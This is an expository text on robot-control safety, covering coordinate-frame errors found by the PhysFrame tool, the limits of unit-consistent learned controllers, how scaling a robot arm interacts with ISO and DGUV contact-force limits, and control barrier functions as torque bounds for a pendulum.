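A position such as (1, 2, 3) has meaning only in a *frame of reference*, which consists of an origin and three axes. By ROS convention, the axes of a robot's body frame point forward, left and up, while those of a camera's optical frame point right, down and forward. An obstacle 2 metres ahead of the camera and half a metre to the left is at (−0.5, 0, 2) in the optical frame. If a program reads these numbers as body coordinates, it places the obstacle half a metre behind the robot and 2 metres above it, so the robot does not stop for it.

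*PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that looks for coordinate-frame errors in ROS programs written in C++. The tool treats the frame as part of a variable's type. Two positions can be added only if they are in the same frame, and a *transform*, which converts positions from one frame to another, can be applied only to a position in the frame it starts from. The tool infers frames from the names in the messages and from ROS conventions, so programmers don't have to declare anything.

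The paper's example of a simple robot has 13 coordinate frames, and a commodity robot may have up to 81. ROS arranges the frames in a tree, where each frame except the root has one parent. Developers write one transform for each link, 12 in the example, and ROS combines them into the 156 possible conversions between frames. An error in one transform affects every conversion that uses it.

In one case, developers connected a mapping program to ROS. Their code rotated the axes from forward-left-up to the mapping program's right-down-forward but never rotated them back. The tool multiplied the rotation matrices in the code, compared the resulting axes with the ROS convention and reported the mismatch.

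Kate and colleagues ran the tool on 180 projects and checked its reports by hand:

| Problem | Reports | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| missing frame name | 120 | 100 |
| transform with a reversed name | 33 | 29 |
| wrong transform | 17 | 8 |
| faulty tree of frames | 12 | 12 |
| other | 8 | 5 |
| total | 190 | 154 |

Most of these problems don't make a robot move wrongly by themselves. A missing name becomes dangerous when someone else reuses the code and assumes the wrong frame. Only 16 of the 154 correct reports are in categories that the researchers say affect correctness. They sent 52 reports to developers of active projects, who replied to 18 and accepted 15.

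The tool is least reliable on wrong transforms, which are the most direct hazard. A sensor mounted at a right angle can look the same in the code as a change of axis convention. The tool also tracks only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, so it can't detect a camera tilt entered as 15 degrees instead of 20. With a learned controller, any such check ends at the network, because the network receives a position as three plain numbers.

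### Angle and kind of quantity as extra dimensions

Some physicists have proposed giving angle a dimension of its own, which one can write as A. Torque then becomes energy per angle, M L² T⁻² A⁻¹, so a checker could reject an energy value sent to a motor. The cost is an extra constant θ₀, equal to 1 radian, in many formulas. The pendulum equation becomes

(m l²/θ₀²) θ̈ − (m g l/θ₀) sin(θ/θ₀) = τ.

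Treating angle as its own dimension, A, doesn't reduce the number of dimensionless groups, because it adds one dimension and one quantity. It also doesn't distinguish degrees from radians, since both are units of A, so a checker would still have to compare the units themselves.

A more general approach is to label each variable with its kind, such as "shoulder torque" or "elbow torque". This would catch the swapped joints. But valid calculations often combine different kinds, as when kinetic energy is added to potential energy or a torque is multiplied by an angle to give an energy. Someone has to write rules for every permitted combination, and most robot programmers don't declare even ordinary units.

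A unit checker could treat forward, left and up as three different kinds of length. This works as long as all rotations are by 90 degrees. After a 30-degree turn, the new forward coordinate combines the old forward and left coordinates, but the labels forbid adding those two. The checker therefore needs to track coordinate frames and the transforms between them. These labels also don't catch a wrong sign or a wrong dimensionless number.

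### Missing and mistaken context

Girard states that his analysis of the pendulum assumes there are no hidden variables. If one exists, the units in every equation still balance, but the controller's command can be wrong.

Delay is a good example. Suppose pendulum A balances with the law from the previous section,

τ = −20.05 sin θ − 6.33 θ̇,

and each command reaches the motor d seconds late. For small leans, one can calculate that the pendulum stays up only if d√(g/l) is below 0.60. For pendulum A, that is a delay of 0.19 seconds, so it copes with a delay of 0.1 seconds. A pendulum 10 centimetres long tolerates only 0.06 seconds. If an engineer rescales the law exactly as Girard's theorem prescribes and uses the same slow electronics, the small pendulum falls. Including the delay in the context would have shown that the two systems aren't similar.

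Friction causes a milder failure. Close to upright, the law's torque exceeds gravity's by only about 10 newton-metres per radian of lean. If the pivot has 1 newton-metre of dry friction, pendulum A can get stuck at a lean of up to 5.7 degrees. A pendulum half as heavy with the same friction can get stuck at about twice that lean.

A wrong value in the context affects every command, as earlier sections showed for length. If someone enters a mass of 0.4 kilograms for pendulum A instead of 1, every torque is 60 percent too small and the pendulum falls. An ordinary network trained on pendulum A doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't take mass as an input.

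The value can also change during operation. If pendulum A picks up an object of 1.1 kilograms, gravity pushes it over with 21 newton-metres per radian, but the control law supplies only 20.05 to counter it. An ordinary network would fail here too, whereas a dimensionless one would work if someone updated the mass and the motor was strong enough. Industrial robots have the same issue, and ISO 10218-2, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for installed robots (ISO, 2025), includes clauses on setting the payload and the tool's position. Charvet and colleagues suggest using separate policies that estimate the context by moving the machine and observing its response, but moving a machine of unknown mass near people is itself a risk.

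### Inputs outside the trained range

Dimensionless inputs can also take values that never occurred in training. Girard's table for the pendulum covers values of θ̇√(l/g) up to π. A pendulum that falls from the top without motor torque reaches 2 at the bottom. If the motor applies a constant torque of mgl/2 in the direction of motion, the value exceeds π during the second turn, and the table has no entry for it.

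A neural network still returns a number in such a case. A simple model of this replaces sin θ in the first law with θ − θ³/6, a polynomial that a learner might find from small leans. Both versions are unit-consistent, and at half a radian they differ by only 0.05 percent. At 2.5 radians, however, the sine is 0.60 and the polynomial is −0.10, so the polynomial makes the motor push the wrong way.

The dimensionless form makes the problem easier to monitor. Software can record the range of each dimensionless group during training and stop the machine when a value leaves that range. The same limits apply to similar machines of every size. But this test can miss cases where the combination of values never occurred in training, even though each value is within its range.

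### A robot twice as long

Doubling every dimension of a robot arm while keeping the same materials multiplies its mass by eight. With a correctly rescaled controller, the larger arm moves √2 times as fast, exerts eight times the force, and has 8 × (√2)² = 16 times the kinetic energy. The two arms move identically in dimensionless terms, but a person standing nearby is the same size in both cases, so a motion that is safe around the smaller arm may be unsafe around the larger one.

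ISO 10218-1, the standard for the robot itself, now has a category for weak robots. According to Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, a Class I robot must stay below limits on its moving mass, speed and force by virtue of its construction, without help from safety software. In return, its safety functions may be less reliable than those of other robots. The table applies these limits to a hypothetical arm and its enlarged copy:

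| | Small arm | Copy | Class I limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving mass | 4 kg | 32 kg | 10 kg |
| maximum tool speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.28 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| maximum force | 40 N | 320 N | 50 N |
| kinetic energy | 0.08 J | 1.28 J | none |

(The energies assume that the whole moving mass travels at the speed of the tool, which overstates them.)

The small arm is within all three limits and the copy exceeds all three.

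*Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), lists contact limits for 29 points on the body. If a robot clamps a person, the force may reach 140 newtons on the hand or the chest but only 65 on the face. In a brief impact, after which the body part can move away, the limits are twice as high, except for the head. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even slight injuries. The guide also limits pressure, because a sharp edge can hurt at a low force. The pressure limits come from tests of when 100 people began to feel pain and are set at the third quartile, so about three quarters of the subjects felt pain at or below the limit.

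To test an impact, engineers let the robot hit a measuring device with a spring that imitates the body part. If the robot's motors add no push and all its kinetic energy goes into the spring, the peak force is

F = v√(K m),

where v is the speed, m the moving mass and K the stiffness of the spring. DGUV specifies 75 newtons per millimetre for the hand. The small arm then produces a peak of 110 newtons and the copy 438, while the limit for an impact on the hand is 280.

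To stay within 280 newtons, the small arm may move at up to 0.51 metres per second and its larger copy at up to 0.18. Dimensional rescaling would make the larger arm 1.41 times as fast as the small one, but the contact limit requires it to be 2.8 times slower. A longer arm may also reach a more sensitive part of the body. At 65 newtons, the limit for the face, the larger arm could move at only 0.04 metres per second. DGUV generally requires the layout to rule out contact with the head.

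This is consistent with Girard's theorem. If the controller has to protect people, its context should include the force limit F_max and the stiffness K, which add two dimensionless groups, F_max/(m g) and K l/(m g). For the impact on the hand, F_max/(m g) is 7.1 for the small arm and 0.9 for the copy, and K l/(m g) is four times smaller for the copy. No choice of scaling variables can make the two situations similar, as with the simulated runner whose body length changed. A policy that receives F_max and K as inputs can still be unit-equivariant and learn to slow down, but rescaling a policy trained only for the small arm can't produce it.

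An energy limit would lead to the same conclusion. A draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery* allows 0.18 joules per square centimetre for the mildest group of impacts. If the small arm's contact area is 1 square centimetre, it delivers at most 0.08 joules per square centimetre. The copy has four times the contact area and delivers up to 0.32 joules per square centimetre.

DGUV's values also appear in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that ISO 10218-2 absorbed this specification in 2025 and contains force and pressure limits, and that the European Union recognized the new standards on September 7, 2026. The current figures may differ from those of 2017 because the standards committees received results from newer impact experiments, which DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes. According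 to ISO (2025), ISO 10218-2 doesn't apply to consumer products or to service robots in places open to the public, so the designer of a household robot has to find suitable limits elsewhere.

### The case for the constraint

Proponents of unit consistency can reply that it was never meant to replace a safety analysis. Girard presents dimensionless policies as a way to reuse results. The constraint has few drawbacks when the context is known, and it removes a whole class of errors. Testing also requires fewer simulations. Trying ten values of each of the pendulum's five context variables, with 1,000 starting positions for each combination, takes 100 million simulations. In dimensionless form only two context groups remain, so 100,000 simulations are enough. If one of these runs reveals a failure, all similar pendulums fail in the same way.

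This is a strong argument, but the reduction in simulations depends on how complete the context is. Adding the delay creates a third group and raises the number of simulations to a million. Adding the contact limit and the stiffness of the body raises it to 100 million. The same test with physical quantities would then take 100 billion simulations, so the constraint still reduces the number by a factor of 1,000. But in mechanics it can't remove more than three variables, however many are listed. The reduction also assumes that the code is unit-equivariant and that the simulator includes everything that matters on the real machine.

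### What a safety guarantee needs

To guarantee that the pendulum never leans too far, an engineer needs a model of how it responds to torque, a set of safe states, and a limit on outside disturbances. A *control barrier function* combines all three. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. If the controller uses only commands that keep the rate of change of h at or above −αh, where α is a positive constant, h can approach zero but never becomes negative.

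Suppose the lean must stay below a = 20 degrees, or 0.349 radians. One suitable function is

h = a − θ − Tθ̇.

The expression θ + Tθ̇ is the lean that the pendulum would have after a time T at its present speed. If h isn't negative and the lean has reached a, then θ̇ can't be positive, so the pendulum can't go past the limit. Requiring ḣ ≥ −αh and inserting the equation of motion gives the highest torque that is safe:

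τ ≤ (m l²/T)(αh − θ̇) − m g l sin θ − W.

W is the largest disturbance torque, for example from someone pushing the pendulum. A mirror-image condition for the other side gives the lowest safe torque.

The parameters have different dimensions, so they have to be rescaled like everything else. The last column shows the corresponding values for pendulum B, which is twice as long and has a motor twice as strong:

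| Parameter | Dimension | Pendulum A | Pendulum B |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest lean a | none | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| look-ahead time T | T | 0.4 s | 0.57 s |
| rate α | T⁻¹ | 5 s⁻¹ | 3.5 s⁻¹ |
| disturbance W | M L² T⁻² | 1 N·m | 2 N·m |

The motor must be able to supply the required torque. With these values, the most demanding state is a lean of 20 degrees at rest. In that state, gravity exerts a torque of 3.4 newton-metres on pendulum A. The disturbance brings the total to 4.4 newton-metres, which is within the motor's limit of 5.

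Software can apply these two bounds to the output of any policy, including a learned one. Suppose pendulum A leans 10 degrees and is falling further at 0.3 radians per second. The highest safe torque is −2.8 newton-metres. A policy with the wrong sign, τ = +2 m g l sin θ, outputs +3.5, and the software replaces this with −2.8. The correct balancing law outputs the motor's full −5 newton-metres, which the software leaves unchanged. The bounds therefore catch the sign error, which no unit check can detect. They work equally well for a policy that has left its trained range, though they prevent a fall without making the policy good at its task.

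The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the motor is wired backwards, the software's correction pushes the pendulum over. The allowance for disturbances can compensate for a bob up to 29 percent heavier than the entered value, provided nothing else disturbs the pendulum. The calculation also assumes that the controller acts continuously and without delay, so a real digital controller needs a larger margin.

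A person's push doesn't shrink with the pendulum, just as the person next to the enlarged robot doesn't grow with the robot. A similar pendulum 10 centimetres long, with the same mass, has a motor limited to 0.5 newton-metres, and holding the pendulum at 20 degrees leaves only 0.16 newton-metres to spare. A disturbance of 1 newton-metre would be more than the motor has left, and no barrier function could prevent the fall.

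Dimensional analysis can't define the safe set either. Someone has to decide that 20 degrees or 280 newtons is acceptable, just as someone had to notice that the driving rewards discussed earlier tolerated far too many collisions. For industrial robots, it also matters which part of the system enforces the limit. DGUV lets engineers rely on a force or speed limit during contact tests only if it is a designated safety function. They have to switch off any other limit or assume the worst case. They therefore can't rely on a policy having learned to move gently, whether or not its units are consistent.
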